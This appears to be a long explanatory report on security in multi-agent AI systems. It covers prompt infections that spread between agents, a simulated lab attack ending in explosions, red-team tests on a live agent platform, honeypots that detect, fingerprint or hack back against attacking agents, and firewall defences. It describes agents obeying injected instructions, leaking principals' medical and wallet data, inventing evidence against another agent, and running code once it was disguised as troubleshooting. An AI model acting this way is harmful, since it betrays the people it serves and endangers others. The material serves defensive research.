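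The formula makes several assumptions that fail in real networks:

- **Every contact is new.** In a group of seven, a captured agent soon starts messaging agents that the attack has already reached. Growth slows as the group fills up, which produces an S-shaped curve.
- **All agents have similar numbers of contacts.** Suppose 90 agents each exchange messages with 2 peers and 10 agents each do so with 42. The average is 6, so a conversion probability of 0.1 seems to give a safe 0.6. But 70% of messages go to the 10 busy agents, so a newly captured agent has 30 contacts on average and $R$ is about 3.
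- **Agents succumb independently.** Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses. An average probability of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of messages work on nearly every copy and the rest on almost none.
- **The message and the agents stay the same.** Agents reword what they pass on, forget it, or warn each other about it.

The calculation also doesn't measure damage. An attacker who wants one payment needs only a path to the agent that pays, so a chain that dies out after three steps may be long enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest research on epidemics, financial contagion and false news as a starting point for more realistic models.

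Malicious prompts spread in some early simulations and died out in others. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote a malicious prompt that told each agent to copy it to the next. They tested it in simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The prompt reached every agent in a town of ten in an average of 4.7 turns. A town of fifty took a little more than twice as long, as expected when each infected agent can infect at most one partner per turn.

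This spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the malicious prompt's importance at 1.94 out of 10, so agents recalled other memories instead and the infection died out after three turns. The prompt spread through the whole town only when it also manipulated the rating, raising its score to 10. The towns were also easy to attack because Lee and Tiwari let the attack override the agents' standing instructions.

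In tests on chains of agents working on a task, the prompt infected GPT-4o more easily than the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often garbled the prompt or did nothing with it, while GPT-4o copied it accurately and carried it out. A more capable model may recognise more attacks, but when it misses one, it also passes it on more accurately.

*Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and could store images. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully. If the number of compromised agents doubled every round, reaching a million would take 20 rounds. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. Such an attack would probably spread more slowly through a real network with many different models.

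### A simulated laboratory and false memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) studied how one compromised agent's influence spreads among seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. Their goal was to improve porous materials. Atlas managed the project, Deng operated the laboratory robot, and the other five had specialist roles. All seven could message each other and run code.

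After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the five specialists, chosen at random, a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. They never sent it to Atlas, whose authority would have made the attack too easy, or to Deng, who would probably have acted on it without passing it on. A run ended when the laboratory exploded, the agents stopped messaging, or they reached a message limit.

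In one run without defences, Faraday received the attacker's message and told Curie to suspend all other work for an urgent industrial order. Curie told Atlas that it was redirecting all resources to the order. Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot and follow the safety protocols "as confirmed with Faraday", and Deng ran the code. Deng had not heard from the attacker or Faraday, and the instruction looked like a normal one from its manager. It also appeared to have passed a safety check, but Faraday, the agent named as confirming it, was the compromised one.

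The agents reworded the instruction at every step. A filter that searched for the attacker's original text would probably have missed the later versions.

The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's standing prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave the agent a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. These memories described unrelated attacks, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused malicious messages or was wary of them, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop them from spreading, for instance by warning its colleagues.

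To measure this drawback, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often the agents complied. The table shows average results across five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
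| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each figure for explosions comes from 180 runs, so the active vaccine cut explosions from 42 to 18. That is only four fewer than with active instructions, a difference that could easily be chance, and the passive vaccine's improvement over no defence is also uncertain. The difference in cooperation is much larger. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions, but it accepted 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%.

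Results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. Without a defence, GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs. The passive vaccine didn't change that, but the active one raised its share of safe runs to 86.1%. Safety instructions reduced GPT-3.5's share of safe runs from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive version and 66.7% with the active one.

The "tax" in the paper's title therefore applies to the safety instructions. The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation on this measure, but it only tested whether agents accepted six odd requests, not how well they ran a laboratory. Peigné and colleagues also used only 12 fairly simple attack prompts and no attacker that knew about the vaccines.

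In the paper's example of a successful active vaccine, Edison, the captured agent, told Atlas that terrorists had taken over the laboratory and that Atlas must neutralise certain chemicals at once. Atlas ignored the dangerous instruction but told Bohr about the reported emergency, and Bohr passed the report on. The vaccine stopped the explosion, but the false alarm still spread, which might have been enough for an attacker who wanted to disrupt the laboratory's work.

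### The shape of the network

Atlas could pass the instruction to Deng because Deng took orders from Atlas. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three ways of arranging a group. In a linear group, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, all agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical group, a higher agent receives work from several others that also talk among themselves. The researchers made one agent in each group produce subtle errors and measured how much worse the group's results became.

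| Structure | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5% |
| Flat | 10.5% |
| Linear | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues credit the higher agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can notice when one is wrong. In a linear group, no agent has a second answer for comparison.

The order was the same for both models the researchers tested, but the size of the gap is less certain. They tested only two systems of each type. Both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, whereas one linear system and one flat system only wrote code, and errors did by far the most damage to code. More importantly, the researchers never corrupted the agent at the top. In the hierarchical groups, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver whose work another agent judged. A compromised manager would have a short path to every agent below it. The faulty agents also only made mistakes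 and didn't try to persuade other agents, so the results are better evidence about sabotage than about how influence spreads.

*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested deliberate deception in a network of twelve agents. Researcher agents gathered facts, verifiers checked them, publishers wrote reports, and coordinators made the decisions. A hostile agent gave one researcher three misleading reports, and the other agents then worked as usual. All of them ran on Qwen3-4B, the small model from Boots's experiment on appeals to earlier agreements.

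On average, 4.4 of the 11 agents that hadn't received the original reports either marked an unsupported claim as verified or requested an action the user hadn't approved. Some of them would probably have done so without an attacker, since only 38 of 70 networks with no attacker completed their tasks without this kind of lapse or a wrong judgement about whether a brief was ready.

Boots expected public reports to carry the deception further, but the rate was 40% whether or not agents could publish. Agents that couldn't publish could still pass their work along privately. However, 21 of the 90 published reports contained false values marked as verified, and any agent that arrived later could build on those values.

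A separate test compared one publisher with several that all relied on the same source. Coordinators wrongly accepted the claim in 45 of 60 cases with one publisher and in 47 of 60 with several. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that search agents fell more often for apparently independent sources, because Boots's coordinators could see that the reports shared an origin. The failure rate also had limited room to rise, since one publisher already fooled the coordinators most of the time, and in half of the cases the rate was 100% in both conditions.

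Boots also tested ways to undo the damage. All twelve agents received a correction that named either the original source alone or both the source and the later reports that relied on it. Naming the later reports cut the share of agents with invalid decisions from 14.4% to 8.1% and raised the number of faulty reports repaired by their authors from 16 to 36 of 63. Deleting the agents' earlier conversations didn't help. After the misleading reports, coordinators kept requesting unapproved actions in every case, whichever correction they received, and only the software's permission check blocked those actions.

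The dental practice would have to tell its agents that the glove seller lied, and also find the note about the deposit and everything the agents had since written based on it. It could find these only if the notes record where each claim came from.

### Attacks on a live network

Microsoft Research attacked agents that had been working together for weeks on its internal platform, where the test of three false auditors took place. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and each acted for a person. They had a forum, private messages, a marketplace and a currency, and a timer activated them every few minutes, even when no one had given them work.

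In one test, the attacker sent a single message, presented as a relay game, to one agent. The attacker asked it to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The relay used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' principals.

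Each agent forwarded the message to one peer and each peer complied, so $R$ was exactly 1 and the attack neither grew nor died out. The test shows that such a chain can sustain itself without help from the attacker, but not how quickly a branching attack would spread through the whole platform.

A second attack used the forum's reputation system. The attacker persuaded a respected agent to post that another agent had been behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more agents to comment and vote for the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some invented evidence, claiming for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent's comment calling the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that wrote the post added 108 comments. Most of the 42 agents apparently joined without prompting from the attacker.

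In another test, the attacker hid its role more thoroughly. It told one agent to act as a second agent's "onboarding buddy", ask about the second agent's setup and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, so the attacker's name appeared nowhere in the thread. Over five messages, the target disclosed its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact. Checking the go-between's identity would not have exposed the attack, because the go-between was a genuine colleague that believed it was helping.

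Microsoft Research describes such attacks as hard to trace from any single agent's perspective. But someone with records of every message could follow the chain, as the testers did. If the agents belonged to different companies, perhaps nobody would have all the records.

Some agents resisted. When the three false auditors vouched for each other, one agent replied that "a chorus is not a credential". A few developed protective habits without being specifically told to. One, told only to protect its principal's private data, began to post regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

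The manifesto is, so far, only thin evidence that caution can spread along the same routes as an attack. Microsoft Research did not compare the network with a similar one that lacked the manifesto, and it gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto appeared. The false accusation also started as a security warning, so agents that readily pass on warnings need a way to tell true ones from smears.

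In another post, Microsoft Research contrasts GPT-5's struggles on this network with Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance in the simulated marketplace. The contrast isn't good evidence that networks weaken a model's defences, because the two results come from different models. GPT-5 might have done just as badly against a relay game sent by a stranger.

### Public forums for agents

On Microsoft's platform, the testers knew which messages they had sent and could confirm that the person behind the accusing agent had neither written nor approved its post. Observers can rarely be that sure who is behind a post on public forums for agents, such as Moltbook. Microsoft Research mentions an early social network for agents that drew tens of thousands of them within days and quickly filled with spam and scams. It doesn't say how many of those posts agents wrote on their own, or whether other agents fell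 for them.

A post under an agent's name may be the agent's own work, but its owner may also have dictated it or typed it directly. If a person writes a scam and an agent falls for it, that shows that agents on the forum are vulnerable, but not that they manipulate each other. Similarly, a thread in which forty accounts agree could be forty agents persuading one another or one person controlling every account. To establish that one agent manipulated another, a researcher would need the posting agent's instructions and logs, as well as a record of what the victim did after reading the post.

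## Honeypots that defenders set for attacking agents

People watching a public forum can rarely tell who or what wrote a post. Defenders can learn more by building a honeypot, a decoy system for agents to attack, because they control everything the agent interacts with there and can record each request it sends.

### The parts of a decoy

Suppose a glove wholesaler expects AI agents to break into its order system. It sets up a second server that customers have no reason to visit, and makes it realistic enough to hold an intruder's interest. It leaves a password there that appears to open the customer database. The password is a honeytoken, a fake credential that identifies whoever uses it.

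This decoy would catch people and simple scripts as well as agents. To identify the agents, the wholesaler needs a signal that only an agent is likely to give. A login page could ask visitors to explain in a sentence why they need access. A fixed script can't answer, and a person usually takes longer than a language model.

The wholesaler also has to decide how to respond when a visitor takes the bait.

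| Response | What the defender does | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Raises an alarm when anyone touches the decoy | The defender's own systems |
| Delaying | Supplies false leads and slow replies that use up the attacker's time and money | The defender's own systems |
| Identifying | Collects evidence of which model and harness the attacker uses | The defender's own systems |
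| Striking back | Gets the agent to run the defender's code or sabotage its own operation | The attacker's machine, or one the attacker has taken over |

### The first decoys for AI attackers

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, one of two projects that introduced decoys for AI attackers in late 2024, aimed to detect agents. Its creators, Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov, put a seemingly vulnerable server on the public internet and hid prompt injections in its replies. A visitor that followed one was probably a language model, since a script would have ignored the text. Reworr and Volkov also timed visitors' answers to rule out people.

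In about three months the server received 8,130,731 hacking attempts, but only eight visitors looked like AI agents, and only one of those passed both tests. The true number of agents may have been higher, because an agent that ignored the injections would have looked like a script.

Dario Pasquini and colleagues built the other system, Mantis, to fight back. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), Mantis lures an agent to a decoy with an apparent weakness and injects text into the decoy's replies. The text leads the agent to disrupt its own work or to give the defender access to the attacker's machine.

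AI attackers are no longer rare. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a planner divides an attack among several agents. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals had used it against organisations worldwide since at least August, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). The developer withdrew the original in October, but copies kept circulating. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. An exposed console doesn't prove that an attack took place, and some may belong to legitimate security testers, but defenders now have a widely used attack tool to design decoys for.

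### Delaying and diverting an attack

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 defensive techniques, grouped into six strategies. Instead of relying on prompt injection, most of them exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as biases, limited memory and the way models split text into pieces. Cloaks steer an agent away from real assets, honeytokens expose it, and traps keep it busy, for example in a loop. A few techniques counterattack by getting the agent to run untrusted code. The accompanying tool, CHeaT, inserts these defences into a network automatically.

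The honeypots protected all 11 machines in the test, which were built for hacking contests. With so few machines, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about a quarter. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that the attackers in this test were not equipped to recognise deception.

Delaying an attacker can be simple. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, gave ARTEX a web address that appeared to belong to its target but pointed back to the machine ARTEX was running on. ARTEX began building tools to scan itself, which used up model calls that its operator would have had to pay for, as Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*

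If the real target stays reachable, however, the defence works only while the agent prefers the bait. AgentTrap, a 2026 system that places fake entry points beside the real one, reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, cite that result and try to solve the problem by moving the attacker somewhere else:

1. Before any attack, two AI agents study the application's source code, predict where attackers will strike, and plan fake pages, hints and honeytokens.
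2. A router, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, watches each visitor. It treats a visitor as a confirmed attacker if the visitor opens a fake page, uses a honeytoken or attacks one of the predicted weak points.
3. From then on, the router sends everything from that visitor to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

The researchers tested this on web applications with known serious flaws, without telling the attackers what the flaws were.

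| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, the 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX, the same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only 31 of the 40 defended runs in the second row were valid, and 30 of those were on tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without a defence. None of the 30 ended in a compromise, but that result is compatible with a true compromise rate of up to 11.6%.

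In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked on the shadow, so the defence redirected the attack rather than stopping it. Because ARTEX attacked each task only once under each arrangement, the experiment can't show whether the decoys also made its attacks less likely to work. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, which would have given its operator false information.

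An attack still reaches the real application if it succeeds before the router confirms that the visitor is an attacker. The tests also made the router's task easier, because all the attacker's requests came through a separate entrance. On the open internet, an attacker could change its address and start again as a new visitor.

### Identifying the model and harness

Pasquini and Reworr, who had worked separately on the two 2024 projects, later wrote *Say Shibboleth* with other researchers. They wanted to identify an attacking agent's model and harness when the defender can't see the agent's conversation or question it directly. The title refers to a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of a word revealed where they came from.

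Some defenders set decoys that require a visiting agent to supply information before they release a fake prize. One decoy appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. To connect, the agent must name the model it runs on, and the decoy rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. The agent must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback plan, as a company might require, before the decoy releases the worthless keys.

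*Say Shibboleth* calls each step at which a visitor supplies something a gate. A good gate is one where different attackers give different answers. To define this precisely, let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities that two attackers give the answer $x$. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Suppose a gate asks for a username. One attacker enters "admin" 80% of the time and "test" 20% of the time, while another enters "admin" 30% of the time and "test" 70%. The total variation (TV) distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.5+0.5)=0.5$. If both attackers are equally common, a defender who guesses the first attacker for "admin" and the second for "test" is right 75% of the time. For any two equally common attackers, the best guess is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, which rises from 50% when the distance is 0 to 100% when it is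 1.

The power of a gate $g$ to separate attackers is the average distance over all pairs of different configurations $c$ and $c'$, where a configuration is a model together with its harness:

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\,g(A_{c'})\big)\big]$$

Here $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of answers that an attacker with configuration $c$ gives. Nobody can calculate this exactly for free text, because it would require the probability of every possible answer. The researchers approximated it by having agents attack a draft decoy and asking another model to sort the records by attacker. They also asked the attackers what had looked suspicious, and a further model used the results to revise the decoy.

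The researchers tested the finished decoys on 15 models. The agents often gave several names. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave six retired models' names before its own. Taking the first name an agent gave identified the right model in 76% of runs. Skipping names on a list of retired models and placeholders raised this to 89%. If an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from each known model.

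| Evidence | Substation decoy | Decoy posing as a desk that approves changes | Decoy posing as a remote-login server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% | Not collected |
| Both | 91% | 92% | – |

Random guessing would be right 7% of the time, so the writing does help identify the agents, but most of the accuracy comes from asking them for their name. Combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the researchers tested on a harness or type of task they had left out of the training data.

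In a test with five models, the gate obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while a prompt injection telling the agent to report it failed in all 30 runs. Every agent that saw the injection recognised it as one, and many concluded they were in a trap but kept attacking. None objected to the gate during the attack. The agents had already decided to connect to the server, and naming the model looked like an ordinary condition for connecting.

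The researchers built a decoy to identify an agent's harness without asking the agent any questions. The decoy leaks three passwords in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats from the model, so the password the agent uses shows what the model saw. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether the harness sends several requests at once or one after another. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the evidence for it might reflect the model rather than the harness.

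An attacker can tell its agent to lie about its name. When the researchers instructed six models to give a particular false name, the models complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the writing test fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because this test used fewer models and a single task. The researchers suggest ignoring any declared name that has no writing samples on file. Doing so raised overall accuracy under deception from 8% to 79%.

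That fix worked because all three false names belonged to models outside the 15. An attacker that claimed to be one of the other 14 would get past it, unless the defender also checked the name against the writing. The agents were also told to hide only their identity, not to change how they wrote.

Identifying the model behind an attack can help a defender link several attacks or choose a decoy that works on that model, but it doesn't identify the person, since thousands of people may use the same model. A small trial on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by a model and harness that the researchers hadn't tested.

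### Striking back

NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, built seven honeypots for its *ArtexPot* project to hack back against the attacking agent ARTEX, and tested them in a laboratory. The first six executed NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's working environment in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight. That environment also held the operator's passwords and keys.

*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that two models each made three attempts on each of the first six decoys, for 36 runs in total. NebuSec counted a run as a success only if four separate test programs ran, so a brief connection wasn't enough. The company designed the seventh decoy after studying those 36 runs, which makes its perfect score less surprising. As The Hacker News points out, NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so the figures don't show how many attackers such decoys would catch in practice. The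 figures also apply to only one version of ARTEX, and the copies in circulation vary.

The same tests included eight prompt injections. ARTEX downloaded seven of them and followed none. Baldur adapted to the agent's response. ARTEX at first refused to run Baldur's program because it judged the request unsafe. Baldur's server then returned misleading errors that made running the program look like ordinary troubleshooting, and ARTEX ran it. This was a single documented run with one model, but the glove seller used the same tactic when it changed its story after each objection.

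Defenders can detect, delay and identify attacking agents on their own systems, but striking back means running code on someone else's. NebuSec itself warns that doing this without authorisation is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it designed its public decoy to collect basic information and disconnect. *Say Shibboleth* excludes striking back from general use for the same legal reason. A defender may be liable even if the agent fetched the code itself.

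The code could also hit the wrong party. Attackers often work from computers they have already broken into, so it might run on another victim's machine. ARTEX is also a tool for authorised security testing, so the visitor could be a specialist hired by another department.

Publishing a decoy also helps attackers repair their tools. NebuSec's spokesperson responded that secrecy isn't a lasting defence (葉, 2026, *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者*).

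### Innocent visitors

Decoys depend on honest visitors staying away, which is a less safe assumption when the visitors are agents. Suppose the dental practice's buying agent is looking for the wholesaler's stock list and follows every link, including one to the decoy. If the decoy only raises an alarm, a person can check the record and dismiss the alarm. If the router moves the agent to a shadow copy, the agent will read false stock levels and might place an order that nobody will receive. The defender therefore needs to be more certain that a visitor is hostile before redirecting it automatically than before raising an alarm.

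A hostile agent could give a customer's buying agent one of a wholesaler's honeytokens, which are fake passwords planted to detect intruders, and describe it as a customer login. If the buying agent used it, the wholesaler would treat its own customer as an intruder. A honeytoken shows that someone used a fake password, but not how they got it or what they believed it was.

### Agents that recognise decoys

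Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether attackers can learn to spot decoys. They ran the same attacking agent with two prompts, across three models and eleven network arrangements. With the ordinary prompt, the agent identified 19% of the decoys. With a prompt that explained the known signs of a decoy, it identified 97%, and it mistook the real service for a decoy 0.7% of the time.

The agent encountered almost the same signs under both prompts, so it had overlooked evidence under the other prompt that it used under the specialised one. However, the specialised prompt included a rule for classifying well-known open-source decoys. The 97% therefore shows how easily an attacker can use published knowledge, not how well the agent would recognise a new decoy.

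General suspicion seems to help attackers less. Roh and colleagues told their attacking agents to be wary of convenient shortcuts, but the decoys still worked. In five runs, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine.

An attacker that suspects a decoy can save its resources for other targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rank targets by how genuine they look, how serious their flaws are and how many resources the attack has already used. One clue that a machine is a decoy is that it can't send data out. Responsible defenders block outgoing data so that intruders can't use the decoy to attack others. This may make safer decoys easier to recognise, because attackers can notice the block, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, points out.

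Security companies often say that AI attackers are less wary than people. Guy Amir, the chief executive of Vision Security, told reporters that attacking agents take any password or source code they see, while human operators are more guarded. He may be right, but his remark isn't a measurement. Questionnaires that ask models and people to pick out traps are also weak evidence of how they behave in live attacks. A better test would give AI and human attackers the same network, goal and time limit.

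### Agents that take the bait and the real target

An attacking agent can trigger a decoy and still reach a real target. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes tests in a copy of a company's cloud account that had real weaknesses and nine canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched. Agents running a version of ARTEX touched at least one canary in all 59 runs, but still reached a real objective in 11 of them.

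Without the traps, the agents had reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs, so the traps did more than raise alarms. One trap was a fake security report that labelled truly vulnerable resources as honeypots. If attackers learn to avoid decoys, defenders can protect real systems by making them look like decoys. Tracebit, which ran the comparison, sells defences of this kind. It also added all nine traps at once, so the comparison doesn't show which ones mattered.

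Results varied widely between models:

| Model running ARTEX | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached a real objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

GLM-5.3 quickly set off an alarm but still succeeded in more than half of its runs. The successful runs took a median of 48 minutes to reach their first objective, which would give defenders time to step in if they acted on the alarm. Because ARTEX runs several agents at once, trapping one doesn't stop the others. Cisco Talos argues that attackers who automate their work give up stealth for capability, which makes them easier to detect.

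### From decoys to lures

Defenders' decoys and hostile agents' lures can use the same methods. The clearest finding common to both is that agents resist open instructions better than requests that look like part of their task. Attacking agents ignored or rejected prompt injections, but they named their model when a server required it and ran NebuSec's code during routine work. Search agents also rejected hidden commands but accepted false facts.

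A hostile seller could also use gates, for example by asking the buying agent to complete a supplier registration form that requests the name of its software and a short description of its needs. An honest agent has even less reason than an attacker to refuse, because real suppliers ask for the same information. The seller could then choose a scam that works on that model, since models differed widely in how often they fell for the conversational scams in SEA.

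The success rates don't apply to buying agents, because attacking agents search for passwords and open whatever they find, while a buying agent has no reason to touch a leaked key. ArtexPot's results also depend partly on ARTEX's design. A code review by Café Security Research found that ARTEX skips the approval step for every agent, a passive vulnerability that a better-built agent wouldn't have.

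A canary works as soon as an agent touches it, while the glove seller also needs the agent to pay. Tracebit's 59 out of 59 is therefore comparable to the number of agents that open the seller's page, not the number that pay. Many of the most capable commercial models also refused to carry out attacks for *Say Shibboleth*, so its sample leaned towards models that were willing to. We don't know whether those models are easier or harder to lure during honest work. Finding out would require testing the same gates on ordinary buying agents.

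## Defences that let agents keep cooperating

An agent that distrusts everyone is safe but can't do its job. If the dental practice's buying agent refused all unknown suppliers, it would turn away the honest ones along with the hostile ones. Judging a defence therefore requires measuring how much honest business it prevents as well as how many attacks it stops.

### When it pays to deal with a stranger

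Suppose the practice gains 10 from a deal with an honest supplier and loses 990 from a deal with a hostile one. If a share $q$ of unknown suppliers are hostile, the average result of a deal is

$$10(1-q)-990q=10-1000q$$

Dealing with strangers pays only if fewer than 1% of them are hostile.

Now suppose the agent runs a check that stops 90% of hostile suppliers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. A rejected supplier brings neither gain nor loss, so the average result per supplier is

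$$0.95\times 10(1-q)-0.10\times 990q=9.5-108.5q$$

This stays positive until about 8.8% of suppliers are hostile. A harsher check that stopped 99% of hostile suppliers but rejected half the honest ones would raise the limit to about 34%. But if only 0.5% of suppliers were hostile, the practice would average 5.0 per supplier with no check, 9.0 with the milder check and 4.9 with the harsher one.

The 90% figure applies only to attackers who haven't adapted to the check. In the table, hostile suppliers learn to pass the check more often, while it still rejects 5% of honest ones.

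| Hostile suppliers that pass | Largest hostile share at which dealing pays | Average result per supplier if 5% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8% | +4.1 |
| 25% | 3.7% | −3.4 |
| 50% | 1.9% | −15.7 |
| 95% | 1.0% | −38.0 |
| 100% | 0.95% | −40.5 |
| No check | 1.0% | −40.0 |

An attacker only has to pass the check a quarter of the time to turn a profitable policy into a losing one. An attacker that can return under new names may not need to get better at passing, because with a 10% chance on each of seven independent attempts, it has a 52% chance of passing at least once.

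The practice can also limit how much a hostile supplier could take. If it caps the loss at 90, dealing is profitable until 10% of suppliers are hostile, even with no check. Adding the original check raises that threshold to 51%, or to 17% if half the hostile suppliers pass it. A cap works even if the agent doesn't recognise any supplier as hostile, but it may rule out some large honest orders.

| Defence | What it inspects | What it blocks | What it misses | Main cost |
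|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters between agents | Incoming messages and outgoing data | Pressure, off-task requests, needless disclosure | False facts in a permitted format | Extra model calls, less flexible conversation |
| Permission checks | Each proposed action | Actions outside the rules | Bad choices within the rules | Blocked legitimate tasks |
| Plans fixed in advance | What reaches the planning model | Instructions hidden in data | False data that steers the plan | Tasks that need replanning |
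| Signed identity and provenance | Who sent a message, where a claim came from | Impersonation, secretly altered tools | Lies from genuine senders | Shared standards and record-keeping |
| Reputation | Past dealings | Cheats who don't wait | Cheats who do | Less business for honest newcomers |
| Network isolation | Messages across a group | Further spread | The first victims | Honest agents cut off by mistake |

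### Filters between agents

A network firewall controls which traffic may pass between a trusted system and the outside world. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to conversations between agents. In the paper's test, an assistant with access to a user's calendar, emails, medical data and purchases planned a trip with an outside AI travel agent. The travel agent sometimes tried to extract private data, sell unnecessary extras or get the assistant to delete calendar entries.

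The researchers placed three filters around the assistant, each of them a language model applying rules:

- **Input firewall:** rewrites the travel agent's messages as structured lists of items, prices and dates, without the sales talk.
- **Data firewall:** reduces the user's data to what the task needs. It never sees the outside conversation, so the travel agent can't talk it into anything.
- **Trajectory firewall:** compares each of the assistant's decisions with the rules and has it try again if it breaks one.

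A model wrote the rules for the data and trajectory firewalls after comparing records of honest and hostile conversations. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in 40 runs with GPT-4o.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary assistant | Assistant told to stick to its task | With data and trajectory firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the user's health details | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Getting calendar entries deleted | 45% | 22% | 0% |
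| Learning what the user has bought | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Learning where the user has travelled | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Obtaining the code for a booked hotel | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Learning what is in the calendar | 25% | 10% | 0% |

The researchers describe this in their introduction as a fall in leaks from 70% to less than 2% at worst. The 2% is probably a single run, and a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce no successes in 40 runs. The rules for protecting data came from attacks on one user's purchase history, but they also protected other users and other kinds of data.

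The calendar attack shows why limiting data can work better than asking an agent to be careful. The user asked the assistant to clear the week of the trip, and the travel agent tried to get it to delete entries just before or after that week. The data firewall showed the assistant only the trip dates, so it had no other entries to delete.

Upselling was harder to stop. A hostile travel agent sold an average of 1.35 extras to an assistant told to stick to its task, and 0.40 to one with all three firewalls. The extras stayed within the user's budget, so a spending limit alone would have allowed them.

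The firewalls did little harm when the travel agent was honest. The assistant booked as many activities as it did without them, though the activities' average rating fell from 9.1 to 8.2 out of 10, and it still accepted 50 to 60% of honest offers of a better hotel.

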